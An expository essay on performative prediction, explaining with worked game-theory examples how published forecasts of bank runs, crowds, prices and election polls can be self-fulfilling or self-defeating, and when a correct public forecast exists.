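# Forecasts that people act on: the game between a forecaster and its audience

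## What game do a forecaster and its audience play?

A public forecast of what people will do can change what they do. An election poll may draw undecided voters to the leader or to the trailing candidate, and a traffic app that shows a clear road may fill it with cars. The forecaster announces a prediction, and the audience hears it before taking the actions that produce the outcome. Economists have studied forecasts of this kind since the 1920s. Computer scientists began studying them around 2020 under the name *performative prediction*, where "performative" means that the prediction affects what it predicts.

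The economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, thought in 1928 that this effect made economic forecasting hopeless. He expected any forecast with enough authority and reach to set off economic activity that would change the outcome and make the forecast wrong. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the first formal reply to 1954. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, argued that a forecaster can allow for a forecast's effect and still be right, provided that the audience's reaction has no sudden jumps.

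When people act on a forecast, whether it comes true depends on what they want and, often, on what each of them expects the others to do. Game theory is the part of economics that studies how people choose when the best choice depends on what others do.

### Informing and influencing

Some forecasts only inform, because what they predict is already settled or will happen the same way whoever is listening. The sociologist Robert Merton noted in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) that predictions of the return of Halley's comet have no effect on its orbit. *Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2023) uses the weather as its example of a forecast without feedback. A weather forecast can lead people to go hiking or evacuate a town, but it doesn't change the weather.

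Other forecasts influence the outcome they predict. In another of Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu's examples, a marketing department forecasts next quarter's sales, and the managers see that the figure is well below their target and respond with discounts and more advertising, which may raise sales. Central banks have the same difficulty on a larger scale, because the staff's inflation forecast influences the interest rate, which in turn affects inflation. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which are not published and so cannot affect the outcome.

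A forecast of people's own behaviour both informs and influences them. Suppose a city puts on a free concert in a park and someone publishes a forecast of the crowd size. Each resident would like to know what everyone else will do but can't see it for herself, so she uses the forecast to decide. She may stay away to avoid the crush, or go because a full park is more fun. But everyone else has read the same forecast and is making the same calculation, and their decisions determine the size of the crowd. Because the forecast influences people by informing them, the forecaster can avoid influencing them only by saying nothing or by addressing people who don't believe the forecast.

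### The reaction function

The *reaction function*, f, maps forecasts to outcomes. If the forecaster announces p, then f(p) is the outcome or, where chance plays a part, the probabilities of the possible outcomes. A forecast p is *self-fulfilling* if f(p) = p, meaning that it matches what happens after it is announced. Mathematicians call such a p a *fixed point* of f. For the comet, f is constant because the same outcome follows every forecast, so the only fixed point is the accurate forecast. For a crowd or a bank, f may have several fixed points.

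Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example with three. A newspaper publishes the probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run, and its readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The true probability of a run is then

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

If the newspaper announces 30 percent, the chance of a run becomes 24.6 percent, so the forecast was too high. If it announces 70 percent, the chance becomes 71.8 percent, so the forecast was slightly too low. At 10, 60 and 90 percent the product on the right is zero, so any of these three forecasts would be exactly correct for the same bank and the same readers. The function gives the chance of a run only for a given forecast, so it can't be used to find a chance that doesn't depend on the forecast.

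A forecast can also be *self-defeating*, meaning that people respond to it in ways that make it less likely to come true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a traffic service that predicts a quiet road and so attracts drivers to it. They contrast this with a video platform that predicts a visitor will like a clip and displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely.

The newspaper's forecast is *probabilistic*, meaning it gives a probability to each possible outcome. A *point forecast* names a single value or outcome, such as inflation of 3 percent or the failure of the bank, and is either right or wrong when the day arrives. A probabilistic forecast of a 10 percent chance is self-fulfilling if the chance is in fact 10 percent once the newspaper has printed it, which nobody can check against one day's events. A point forecast of a quantity usually summarizes a range of possibilities.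 Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu point out that the summary it gives, such as the mean or the median, depends on the penalty the forecaster faces for errors.

### Two people, two time slots

In game theory, a *game* consists of players, the actions open to each, and the payoff each one gets from every combination of actions. A player's *best response* is the action that pays her most given what the others do. In a *Nash equilibrium*, every player is playing a best response, so no player gains by changing only her own action. John Nash introduced the idea in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950). In *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951), he spelled out the underlying assumption that each player acts independently, without communicating with the others. When a game has several equilibria, players who can't communicate may have no way of settling on the same one. A public forecast can help them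 do so because they have all seen it.

Ann and Ben both use a small gym, and each must choose slot 0 or slot 1. Each gets a payoff of 1 for being alone and 0 for sharing. The first number in each cell is Ann's payoff, and the second is Ben's.

| | Ben: slot 0 | Ben: slot 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: slot 0** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Ann: slot 1** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

With Ann's slot written first and Ben's second, (0,1) and (1,0) are Nash equilibria. *Coordinating users of shared facilities via data-driven predictive assistants and game theory* (Geiger, Besserve and colleagues, 2018), a paper on apps that forecast crowding, uses a two-person example with the same two equilibria. Both are *pure*, which means that nobody randomises. They are also *strict*, which means that anyone who changes her choice alone ends up worse off. Here, whoever moves lands in the other's slot and her payoff drops from 1 to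 0.

In a third equilibrium, Ann and Ben each toss a fair coin to pick a slot. If Ben takes either slot with probability one half, Ann's expected payoff is one half whichever slot she picks, so she can't do better than toss a coin, and neither can Ben. An equilibrium in which at least one player randomises is called *mixed*. This one is poor because the two collide half the time. A player randomises only between actions that are equally good for her, so no mixed equilibrium is strict. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, though some games have only mixed ones.

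We now add a forecaster who announces where both people will go, and we assume that each person believes the announcement about the other and plays a best response to it.

| Forecast | What Ann and Ben do | Does it come true? |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (1,1) | No |
| (1,1) | (0,0) | No |
| (0,1) | (0,1) | Yes |
| (1,0) | (1,0) | Yes |

The table gives the full reaction function for point forecasts in this game. If the forecaster predicts a collision in slot 0, both people go to slot 1 and collide there. If the forecaster predicts either pure equilibrium, each person's only sensible choice is to do what was predicted.

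The mixed equilibrium is more awkward because the payoffs don't determine how people react to a forecast of it. Suppose the forecaster announces that each person will take each slot with probability one half. Ann and Ben are then both indifferent between the slots. If they toss coins, the forecast is right. If each goes to slot 0 when indifferent, they meet there every time and the forecast is badly wrong. Deriving a reaction function from the payoffs therefore requires a rule for ties, and Geiger and colleagues include one in their model.

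### Stay or leave

The slots game rewards people for choosing differently, but in the next game each player wants to match the other. Two depositors with money in a bank each choose whether to stay or leave. Staying pays 3 if the other stays and 0 if the other leaves, while leaving pays 1 either way.

| | Other stays | Other leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **First stays** | 3, 3 | 0, 1 |
| **First leaves** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

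The game has two pure equilibria, both strict: both depositors stay, since one who leaves alone would get 1 instead of 3, or both leave, since one who stays alone would get 0 instead of 1. To find the mixed equilibrium, let q be the probability that the other depositor stays. Staying pays 3q on average and leaving pays 1, so the two are equal when q = 1/3. If each depositor stays with probability 1/3, neither can do better by changing strategy, but each earns an average of only 1, the same as in a panic.

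One third is also the threshold for forecasts. A depositor who believes the forecast stays if p, the forecast probability that the other will stay, is above one third, and leaves if p is below it. If the forecaster announces 80 percent for each depositor, both will certainly stay, and if it announces 20 percent, both will certainly leave. Only forecasts of 0 and 100 percent reliably come true. A forecast of exactly one third leaves the depositors indifferent, which creates the same problem with ties as before. The newspaper's readers in the earlier example react more gradually, as expected in a large population whose members are not all equally nervous.

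Merton's essay, which gave the self-fulfilling prophecy its name, opens with a bank run as well. In 1932 the fictitious Last National Bank is sound. A rumour goes round that it is insolvent, depositors queue to get their money out, the queues alarm other depositors, and by the next day the bank has failed. Merton defined the self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" which provokes behaviour that makes it true. Falsehood at the outset is part of the definition. He stressed it because the prophet will later point to the collapse as proof of having been right all along. (The opposite case, a prophecy that destroys itself, he called "suicidal" and left to a footnote.)

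Later work on forecasting games uses the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" more broadly than Merton did. Geiger and colleagues apply it to any forecasting policy whose announcements match the outcomes they lead to, and Oesterheld and colleagues require only that f(p) = p. Neither definition depends on what would have happened without the forecast, so a public forecast that both depositors will stay counts even if they would have stayed anyway. Merton's definition excludes this case because nobody believed anything false.

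In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, the sociologist Biggs (2011) loosens Merton's definition by allowing the initial belief to be "false or arbitrary", where arbitrary means that a different belief would have created a different reality. Biggs also tightens the definition by requiring that at least some of the people involved misunderstand what has happened and think that their belief merely reflected the facts. This excludes conventions. British drivers, for example, keep left because they expect other drivers to keep left, and they know that this is the reason. A forecast that traffic in Britain will keep left tomorrow is therefore self-fulfilling in the wide sense but not in Biggs's. Forecasts that help people coordinate are much more like this convention than like Merton's rumour. The rumour also differs from the forecasts in the staying game because it was about the bank's books rather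 than the depositors themselves.

### When the forecaster plays too

In the games so far, only the audience members are players. The forecaster has no payoff, and everyone sees the forecast before choosing. Geiger and colleagues' theory has this structure, with users who trust the app and choose the best slot given its forecast. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2024) also has this structure. Its players must decide whether to pay towards averting a shared disaster, and if too few pay, everyone risks losing what they have. When paying costs less than the expected loss and one contributor alone is not enough, a single group has two kinds of pure equilibrium, one where nobody pays and one where exactly the required number do. The players can also stop trusting the forecaster if its record is bad.

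A forecaster may have aims of its own, however, and then it belongs in the game. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu give theirs a penalty equal to the square of the forecast error and set it against a decision maker who responds to what it announces. Oesterheld and colleagues study an expert, human or AI, who picks the forecast with the highest expected score. The simplest version has a forecaster who says High or Low, earns 1 for being right and 0 for being wrong, and faces a public that acts as a single player and determines which of the two occurs. If the public also earns 1 when it matches the forecast, the payoffs (forecaster's first) are these:

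| | Public makes it High | Public makes it Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecaster says High** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Forecaster says Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game has two pure equilibria, one where both players choose High and one where both choose Low. The forecaster is right in both and has no reason to prefer either.

Suppose instead that the public earns 1 for proving the forecaster wrong. It can do so without spite, as when drivers avoid whichever road the forecaster calls busy.

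| | Public makes it High | Public makes it Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecaster says High** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Forecaster says Low** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

No cell is an equilibrium, because the public gains by switching when the forecast is right and the forecaster gains by switching when it is wrong. The only equilibrium is mixed. Each side chooses High half the time, so the forecast is right half the time.

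That equilibrium requires the public to act without having seen the forecast. *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, by Brams and Kilgour, analyses games of this kind, in which one player predicts another's choice, and the other knows how reliable the predictions are but not what the prediction is. When a forecast is published, the public sees it before acting, and a defiant public always does the opposite: f(High) = Low and f(Low) = High, with no fixed point. The order of moves also affects what a forecaster wants to announce in friendlier games, but here it means that no point forecast can come true. The forecaster can only try announcing a probability of High between 0 and 1, and whether that works depends on how the public reacts to these intermediate forecasts.

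## Which forecasts can come true when people react to them?

Most audiences react less sharply than a public that always does the opposite of what it hears. A slightly different forecast changes the behavior of slightly more or slightly fewer people. The 1954 proofs by Grunberg and Modigliani and by Simon apply to gradual reactions like these.

### The argument from 1954

Grunberg and Modigliani considered the market for an ordinary commodity, where suppliers decide how much to produce based on the price they expect. A published price forecast changes their expectations, which changes how much they produce and therefore the price. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) reduces their model to one equation, p = R(P), where P is the public forecast, p is the price that follows it, and R is the same reaction function as f.

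In an invented market, growers who expect a price of P dollars a tonne bring P/2 tonnes to sell, and Q tonnes sell for 12 − Q dollars a tonne. If the growers believe a forecast of P dollars, the price will be f(P) = 12 − P/2. When the forecast is 10 dollars, they bring 5 tonnes and the price is 7. When it is 6 dollars, they bring 3 tonnes and the price is 9. When it is 8 dollars, they bring 4 tonnes and the price is exactly 8, as forecast.

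The general proof assumes that the reaction function is *continuous*, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast produces only a small change in the outcome. It also assumes that the outcome is *bounded*, meaning that it stays within fixed limits. Without limits, the price could always end up a dollar above whatever the forecaster announced, and no forecast would be right. Vote shares and probabilities are always bounded because they can't leave the range from 0 to 1.

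Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that when the forecast is a single number in that range, the proof needs only the intermediate value theorem from calculus. Let g(p) = f(p) − p, the amount by which the outcome exceeds the forecast. At p = 0 the outcome can't be below the forecast, so g(0) is zero or positive. At p = 1 the outcome can't be above the forecast, so g(1) is zero or negative. Since f has no jumps, neither does g, so g(p) must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1, and there f(p) = p. On a graph, the curve of f starts on or above the diagonal line where outcome equals forecast and ends on or below it, so it must touch the line somewhere.

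Proving that a correct forecast exists for several outcomes at once, such as the vote shares of three candidates, requires a stronger result, which the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer proved in the early twentieth century. Brouwer's theorem states that a continuous function from a set back into itself has a fixed point if the set is bounded, includes its own boundary and is convex (the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it). Here, a fixed point is a forecast that matches the result after people react to it. The possible forecasts for three candidates form a triangle, which meets the conditions on the set, so a correct forecast exists if the result varies continuously with the forecast. The theorem does not give a method for finding that forecast.

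Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that if a forecaster can predict correctly in private, then a correct public prediction exists too (quoted in Rochberg, 1967, *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*). They did not address whether correct private prediction is possible. Later critics disputed their further claim that the world normally meets their two conditions.

The argument had a large effect on economics. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), John Muth built on it in 1961 when he proposed rational expectations, the hypothesis that people expect what the correct economic model predicts. In the invented market, growers with rational expectations would work out the price of 8 dollars themselves and wouldn't need a forecaster. Modigliani and Simon both had a low opinion of the hypothesis.

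### An election poll

Simon's subject was election polls, which can produce a *bandwagon effect*, where voters move towards the candidate who is ahead, or an *underdog effect*, where they move towards the one who is behind. Suppose a candidate would get 48 percent of the vote if no poll appeared, and also if a poll showed a dead heat. Suppose too that each extra point in the published forecast gains her 0.3 of a point on election day. If P is the forecast of her share, then

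f(P) = 0.48 + 0.3(P − 0.5).

A pollster who publishes the private forecast of 48 percent will be wrong, because the candidate loses some votes when people hear she is behind, and she ends up with 47.4 percent. The correct public forecast satisfies f(P) = P, which here means 0.48 + 0.3(P − 0.5) = P, so P is 0.471, or 47.1 percent. With an underdog effect of the same strength, the 0.3 becomes −0.3 and the correct forecast is 48.5 percent. Both are within one point of the private forecast.

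Before 1954, people who thought the problem insoluble usually cited an infinite regress. The pollster sees that publishing 48 will produce 47.4, so she decides to publish 47.4, but that would produce 47.2, and so on. In this example the corrections shrink and lead to 47.1. The philosopher Roger Buck took this to be the point of Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem, and concluded that correct public prediction is possible when the corrections converge. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that he had made "an admittedly tempting mistake". Their theorem doesn't require convergence. If f(P) = 1 − P, a forecaster who starts from 30 percent will correct it to 70, then back to 30, without getting any closer, but she can solve P = 1 − P and find that a forecast of 50 percent would be right.

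### When the reaction jumps

Now suppose that everyone in a town has the same threshold and goes out for the evening only if the forecast turnout is under 60 percent. Every forecast below 60 percent then leads to a turnout of 100 percent, and every other forecast leads to a turnout of zero, so no forecast comes true. The curve of f jumps from above the diagonal to below it at 60 percent.

In 1994 the economist Brian Arthur gave the classic example of a forecast that can't come true when people react to it. Each week 100 people decide whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Those who go enjoy the evening if fewer than 60 turn up, and otherwise would rather have stayed at home. Nobody publishes a forecast in Arthur's version, so people have to make their own, but any forecast they all share will still be wrong. In Arthur's simulations people used different rules of thumb to predict attendance,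 and it fluctuated around 60.

A single official can create the same kind of jump. Suppose 12,000 people would come to a concert in the park, but an official will cancel it if the forecast is above 10,000. No forecast can come true, because any forecast above 10,000 leads to an empty park and any other forecast leads to a crowd of 12,000.

Only a downward jump can leave no forecast that comes true. For that to happen, the curve must jump from above the diagonal to below it, which an upward jump can't do. In the earlier banking game, the two depositors' reaction jumps upward at a forecast of one third, and forecasts of 0 and 100 percent still come true. This is one reason Grunberg and Modigliani described their conditions as sufficient but not necessary.

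There are two ways to change the example of the town so that a forecast can come true. One is to let people have different thresholds. Suppose the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, so that some people will go out only if the place is nearly empty and others don't mind a crowd. When the forecast is P, everyone with a threshold above P goes, which is a share 1 − P of the town. So f(P) = 1 − P, and a forecast of 50 percent comes true.

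The other repair keeps everyone identical but lets them randomise. If going out and staying in are equally good when turnout is 60 percent, a forecast of exactly 60 percent leaves everyone indifferent. If each person goes out with probability 0.6, the expected turnout is 60 percent. The actual turnout will typically differ from this by about 5 people in a town of 100 and by about 500 in a city of a million. This repair is weak because indifferent people have no reason to choose a probability of 0.6 over any other.

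Small differences in taste can remove that weakness. Suppose the thresholds follow a bell curve centred on 60 percent with a standard deviation of 10 points. The forecast that comes true is then about 58 percent. If the standard deviation shrinks to 1 point, it is 59.8 percent. As people become more alike, the correct forecast approaches the 60 percent that randomising gives, even though nobody randomises and each person only compares the forecast with her own threshold.

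### Are votes continuous?

Simon's use of Brouwer's theorem drew two attacks in the philosophy journal *Inquiry* in 1982. The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert argued that Simon shouldn't have used continuous variables, because votes come in whole numbers, so a vote share moves in steps and Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply to it. Aubert also doubted that mathematics alone could establish what is possible in society, and he thought the proof redundant, since everyone already knew from experience that published election forecasts sometimes come true. The cosmologist John Barrow repeated the point about continuity in a letter to *Times Higher Education* in 1998, after a reviewer of his book *Impossibility* had dismissed it. He wrote that the theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices".

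The objection is mathematically correct. Suppose 101 people tolerate crowds to different degrees, so that each extra person in the forecast puts off exactly one more of them. A forecast of 50 then brings 51 people, a forecast of 51 brings 50, and no forecast is exactly right, though the best ones miss by only one person. Whenever people change their minds one at a time as the forecast changes, some forecast will be within one person of the truth, which is a negligible error in a national election. The objection matters when there are few people, or when many of them switch at the same forecast, as in the town where everyone has the same threshold.

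Forecasting a probability also avoids the objection. A depositor either withdraws her money or doesn't, but the chance that she withdraws it can vary smoothly with the forecast, because the forecaster doesn't know exactly how nervous she is. The bank-run function gives this kind of chance, so it can be continuous even though each depositor makes a yes-or-no choice.

Aubert's doubt about what mathematics can establish is harder to answer. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982), the other attack in *Inquiry*, similarly argues that the main difficulty in Simon's proof is sociological rather than mathematical. The theorem shows that a correct forecast exists *if* people react gradually, and only observation can show whether they do. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance*, the sociologist Richard Henshel concluded in 1995 that real reactions are so rarely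 continuous that the theorem hardly ever applies. That seems too strong for large and varied populations, where small jumps in people's reactions do little harm, but it is plausible for markets where many traders follow the same rule. Aubert's charge of redundancy is weaker. Morgenstern had denied that an influential forecast can be right, and a successful poll doesn't refute him, because it may have influenced no one. Simon replied to his critics in the same issue and defended his side again in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997).

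### How many forecasts come true?

The theorem guarantees at least one correct forecast, but there may be more. The bank-run function of Oesterheld and colleagues, f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), has three, at 10, 60 and 90 percent. They differ in how the chance of a run responds when the newspaper gets the forecast slightly wrong, which depends on the slope of f:

f′(p) = 1 − 1.5[(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6) + (p − 0.1)(p − 0.9) + (p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)].

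At each correct forecast, two of the three products are zero. At 10 percent, for example, the remaining product is (−0.5)(−0.8) = 0.4, so the slope is 1 − 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

| Correct forecast | Slope of f | Chance of a run if the newspaper prints one point more |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 10.4% |
| 60% | 1.225 | 61.2% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 90.6% |

Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent are all correct if printed, but only 10 and 90 are *stable*, while 60 is *unstable*. If the newspaper prints 11 percent instead of 10, readers' reactions make the chance of a run 10.4 percent, which is closer to 10. If it prints 61 percent instead of 60, their reactions make the chance 61.2 percent, which is further from 60. An editor who kept correcting the forecast to match the new chance would move it towards 90 percent, or towards 10 if the first forecast was 59.

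A curve with two stable forecasts generally has an unstable one between them. To cross the diagonal downwards at both 10 and 90 percent, the curve must cross it upwards somewhere in between. If it crosses upwards at an angle, its slope at that point is above 1, which makes the forecast there unstable. The newspaper could print either 10 or 90 percent and be right, but the bank's customers would prefer one outcome to the other.

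There is only one correct forecast if the slope of f is everywhere below 1 in size by some fixed margin. If two different forecasts, p and q, both came true, the outcomes would be exactly as far apart as the forecasts. But this is impossible, because with a slope below 1 in size, changing the forecast from p to q moves the outcome by less than the distance between p and q. Stefan Banach proved a general version that also covers forecasts of several outcomes. It requires the distance between any two outcomes to be at most some fixed fraction, less than 1, of the distance between the forecasts that led to them.

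Both versions of the election example meet this condition, since their slopes are 0.3 and −0.3. Real polls may well meet it too. A review that Rochberg summarised in 1967 found no evidence that polls and early results had a large net effect on elections, though it couldn't rule out small effects. When the forecast is a single number, the condition is stricter than necessary, because only a steep upward slope can produce more than one correct forecast. For example, if f(P) = 1 − P, the slope is −1 everywhere, but 50 percent is still the only correct forecast.

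### What the forecaster has to know

Palacio-Vera objects that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster can find the correct forecast only if she knows every equation in the model, including the one that describes how much people believe her. Each degree of belief gives a different reaction function and so a different correct forecast.

Suppose half the voters in the election example ignore polls, so that the bandwagon effect is 0.15 instead of 0.3. The correct forecast is now 47.6 percent. A pollster who thinks everyone is paying attention will publish 47.1, the candidate will get 47.6, and the pollster will be off by less than half a point. In general, a forecaster who solves the equation with a mistaken reaction function misses by exactly as much as she misjudges the reaction to the forecast she publishes. Mistakes about how people would have reacted to other forecasts don't add to her error.

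This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. The pollster still has to judge how voters will react to a forecast she may never have published before, and past elections show only how voters reacted to the polls they saw. Errors can also build up when one period affects the next. Palacio-Vera describes a 1964 study by Kurt Rothschild of a farm market where prices swing from season to season because farmers plant in response to the price they expect. Rothschild found that perfect public forecasts let the price gradually settle if the market is stable to begin with, while imperfect ones keep it from ever settling.

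Uncertainty raises a different problem. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) took up Grunberg and Modigliani's question in a model of a whole economy whose future is uncertain. In this model, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

### Hermits and trackers

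Palacio-Vera's own model assumes that the forecaster does not know how much people believe her. A very large number of people each choose between two actions, such as going out or staying at home. Those he calls *hermits* do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers choosing between two routes. Those he calls *trackers* do what they expect most others to do, like depositors in a shaky bank. Each person has her own threshold, and after each round people correct their expectations by a fraction α of their error.

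Suppose everyone is a hermit and thresholds are spread evenly, so the correct forecast of turnout is 50 percent. The forecaster announces it, but people don't fully believe her and expect 40 percent, so 60 percent go out. If α is 1, people expect 60 percent next time, 40 percent go, and turnout alternates between 60 and 40 percent forever. If α is 3/4, they expect 55 percent next time and 47.5 percent the time after, and turnout approaches 50 percent. Palacio-Vera concludes that with enough hermits in the group, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how credible she is.

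The forecast comes true here in a weaker sense than f(P) = P. It was off by 10 points on the first evening, and people would have ended up at 50 percent without it. Palacio-Vera also lists conditions that may not hold in practice: there must be only one equilibrium, it must withstand random disturbances, and people must reach it before changing circumstances move it.

If the audience consists only of trackers, whatever they all expect tends to happen, so a private forecaster who can't see their expectations has no basis for a forecast. A public forecaster whom everyone believes can set those expectations herself and be right. In Grunberg and Modigliani's argument, by contrast, correct public prediction depended on correct private prediction. If people only partly believe her, she may be able to predict privately but not publicly. In Palacio-Vera's example, a forecaster announces a share of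 7/8, knowing that the true share will be half of whatever she announces, and privately predicts 7/16. He concludes that no correct public forecast is possible in such a case. This is slightly too strong, because if f(P) = P/2, a forecast of zero still comes true, as the 1954 theorem requires.

Evenly spread thresholds make it easy to see what happens in between. If a share h of the group are hermits and everyone believes the forecast, then

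f(P) = h(1 − P) + (1 − h)P = h + (1 − 2h)P.

If there are equal numbers of hermits and trackers, their reactions cancel and turnout is 50 percent whatever the forecaster announces. With 10 percent hermits, the slope of f is 0.8, and 50 percent is still the only correct forecast. With no hermits, f(P) = P and every forecast comes true.

That last result depends heavily on the thresholds being evenly spread. Palacio-Vera assumes thresholds that follow a bell curve, and these give trackers far fewer correct forecasts. If the curve is centred on 50 percent with a standard deviation of 10 points, and everyone expects exactly the turnout in the forecast, a forecast of 60 percent is above the thresholds of about 84 percent of the group, who all go out. Only 50 percent and two forecasts very close to 0 and 100 percent come true, and the middle one is unstable, as it was for the bank.

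## When is a forecast that comes true a Nash equilibrium among the people it is about?

In the gym example, the point forecasts that came true were exactly the two pure Nash equilibria, (0,1) and (1,0). But a forecast can come true without describing an equilibrium. If everyone in a town went out every evening out of habit, a forecast that everyone would go out would come true, even if each person would have been happier staying home. Geiger and colleagues worked out when a correct forecast describes an equilibrium, and which equilibria a forecaster can announce and be right about.

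### Ben's diary

Their result covers people who don't know each other's circumstances, so it needs a wider notion of equilibrium. In a *Bayesian game*, which the economist John Harsanyi introduced in 1967, each player privately observes a *signal*, such as what is in her diary that day. The players agree on how likely each signal is. A strategy is a rule that gives an action for every signal a player might receive. In a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, each player's rule always gives an action with the highest expected payoff, given her signal and the other players' rules. The equilibrium is strict if that action is always the only best one.

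Suppose that on one day in four Ben has a phone call during slot 1. He finds out in the morning and tells nobody, and missing the call would give him a payoff of −1. Ann always goes to slot 0, while Ben goes to slot 1 on free days and slot 0 on days with a call. Ann is alone three quarters of the time, and would be alone only a quarter of the time if she switched to slot 1. On a free day Ben gets 1 in slot 1 and would get 0 in slot 0. On a day with a call he gets 0 in slot 0 and would get −1 in slot 1. Each would do strictly worse by switching, so this is a strict Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

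A forecaster who can't see Ben's diary can announce that Ann will certainly take slot 0 and that Ben will take slot 1 with a probability of 75 percent. Ann reads the part about Ben and chooses slot 0. Ben reads the part about Ann and chooses slot 1 whenever he is free, which is three days in four, so the forecast is exactly right. Neither of them chooses at random. The forecast contains a probability only because the forecaster doesn't know when Ben has calls.

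### The theorem and its proof

Geiger and colleagues' first theorem compares two situations. In one, people trust a public forecast and each does whatever is best if the forecast is right. In the other, there is no forecaster, and the same people play a Bayesian game. The theorem has two halves:

- If the forecast is exactly right, people's behaviour is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium of the game without a forecaster.
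- If the game without a forecaster has a strict Bayesian Nash equilibrium, a forecaster who announces the outcome it leads to will be exactly right.

To prove the first half, we start with one person, Ann. She chose the best action for the probabilities in the forecast, and since the forecast is right, those are the true probabilities. The part of the outcome that matters to Ann depends on what the others do, and it would have been the same if she had acted differently. Her action is therefore a best response to theirs. The same reasoning applies to everyone else, so their actions form a Nash equilibrium.

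The converse holds for strict equilibria. Suppose a forecaster publishes the probabilities of the outcomes that a strict equilibrium produces. Because the equilibrium is strict, Ann's equilibrium action is her only best action given these probabilities, so she takes it. Everyone else does the same, and together they produce the probabilities in the forecast.

Góis and colleagues give a simpler version for point forecasts that name each person's choice between two actions. If people trust the forecast fully and are never indifferent between the actions, the forecasts that come true are exactly the strict Nash equilibria. The match is exact because every pure equilibrium is strict when no one is indifferent.

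The theorem bears on the question of why players should be expected to reach a Nash equilibrium at all, which the game theorist Aumann (1987) raised in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*. Player 1 should play her part only if she believes that Player 2 will play his, which makes sense only if he believes that she will play hers, and so on. Aumann wrote that many people would find this argument "consistent, perhaps, but hardly compelling". He allowed that equilibrium makes sense if each player somehow knows the others' strategies. A trusted forecast supplies something close to that knowledge. Ann then needs only the forecast and her own preferences, whereas without a forecaster she would have to know what Ben wants and how often he has calls.

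### An investor who moves the price

The proof used the assumption that Ann's own action doesn't change the part of the outcome she cares about. This is true in the gym, where she cares about where Ben goes, and nearly true on a motorway, where one more car makes no noticeable difference. It is false for a large investor, whose own trades can move the price.

Suppose an investor is sure that a share is worth 12 dollars, and she can buy 1 million shares, 2 million or none. She pays the closing price, which will be 10 dollars plus 90 cents for every million shares she buys. A forecaster announces a closing price of 11.80. If the investor takes that price as given, she expects to make 20 cents on each share, so she buys 2 million. The price closes at 11.80, and she makes 400,000 dollars. If she had bought 1 million shares, the price would have been 10.90 and she would have made 1.1 million dollars,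 so her action was not a best response even though the forecast was perfect.

An investor who understood her own effect on the price would ignore the forecast and buy 1 million shares. The forecaster would then have to announce 10.90 to be right.

### Someone who knows more than the forecaster

Geiger and colleagues also assume that nobody knows anything about the others that isn't public. Ben's diary doesn't violate this assumption, because it contains information only about Ben. But suppose Ann sees the diary every morning.

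If Ann keeps following the forecast, she takes slot 0 every day and the forecast remains exactly right. But on days when Ben has a call, she has a collision she could have foreseen. Geiger and colleagues note in a footnote that such behaviour may still be an equilibrium of a different game, in which players don't use everything they know. If Ann uses what she knows, she takes slot 1 on the days of Ben's calls, and the forecast that she will certainly take slot 0 is wrong one day in four.

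This assumption can easily fail in small groups, where people know each other's habits. Strangers on a motorway rarely know anything about each other that the traffic service doesn't.

### Half-trusted forecasts

Both halves of the theorem can fail when people don't fully trust the forecast. In Góis and colleagues' model, each person has her own expectation about the others and weighs it against the forecast according to how much she trusts the forecaster.

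Each of the two depositors stays if they think the chance that the other will stay is above one third. Suppose each gives 30 percent weight to the forecast and 70 percent to a private conviction that the other will leave. If the forecaster announces that both will certainly stay, each puts the chance that the other stays at 30 percent, so both leave. The forecast is wrong even though both staying is a strict equilibrium.

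A forecast that doesn't describe an equilibrium can also come true because people only partly trust it. Suppose the forecaster announces that Ann and Ben will both take slot 0. Each gives the forecast a weight of 40 percent and gives the rest to their own estimate, which is a 10 percent chance that the other will take slot 0. Ann then puts the chance that Ben will be there at 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 46 percent, so slot 0 looks slightly better to her. Ben reasons the same way, and they collide in slot 0 as forecast.

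This can't last if people learn from the forecaster's record. In Góis and colleagues' paper, players update their trust by Bayes' rule, comparing how likely the outcome was under the forecast and under their private expectation. Ann's trust rises from 40 percent to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1), or about 87 percent. If the forecaster repeats the announcement the next day, Ann puts the chance of meeting Ben in slot 0 at about 88 percent and goes to slot 1. Ben also goes to slot 1, so the forecast fails.

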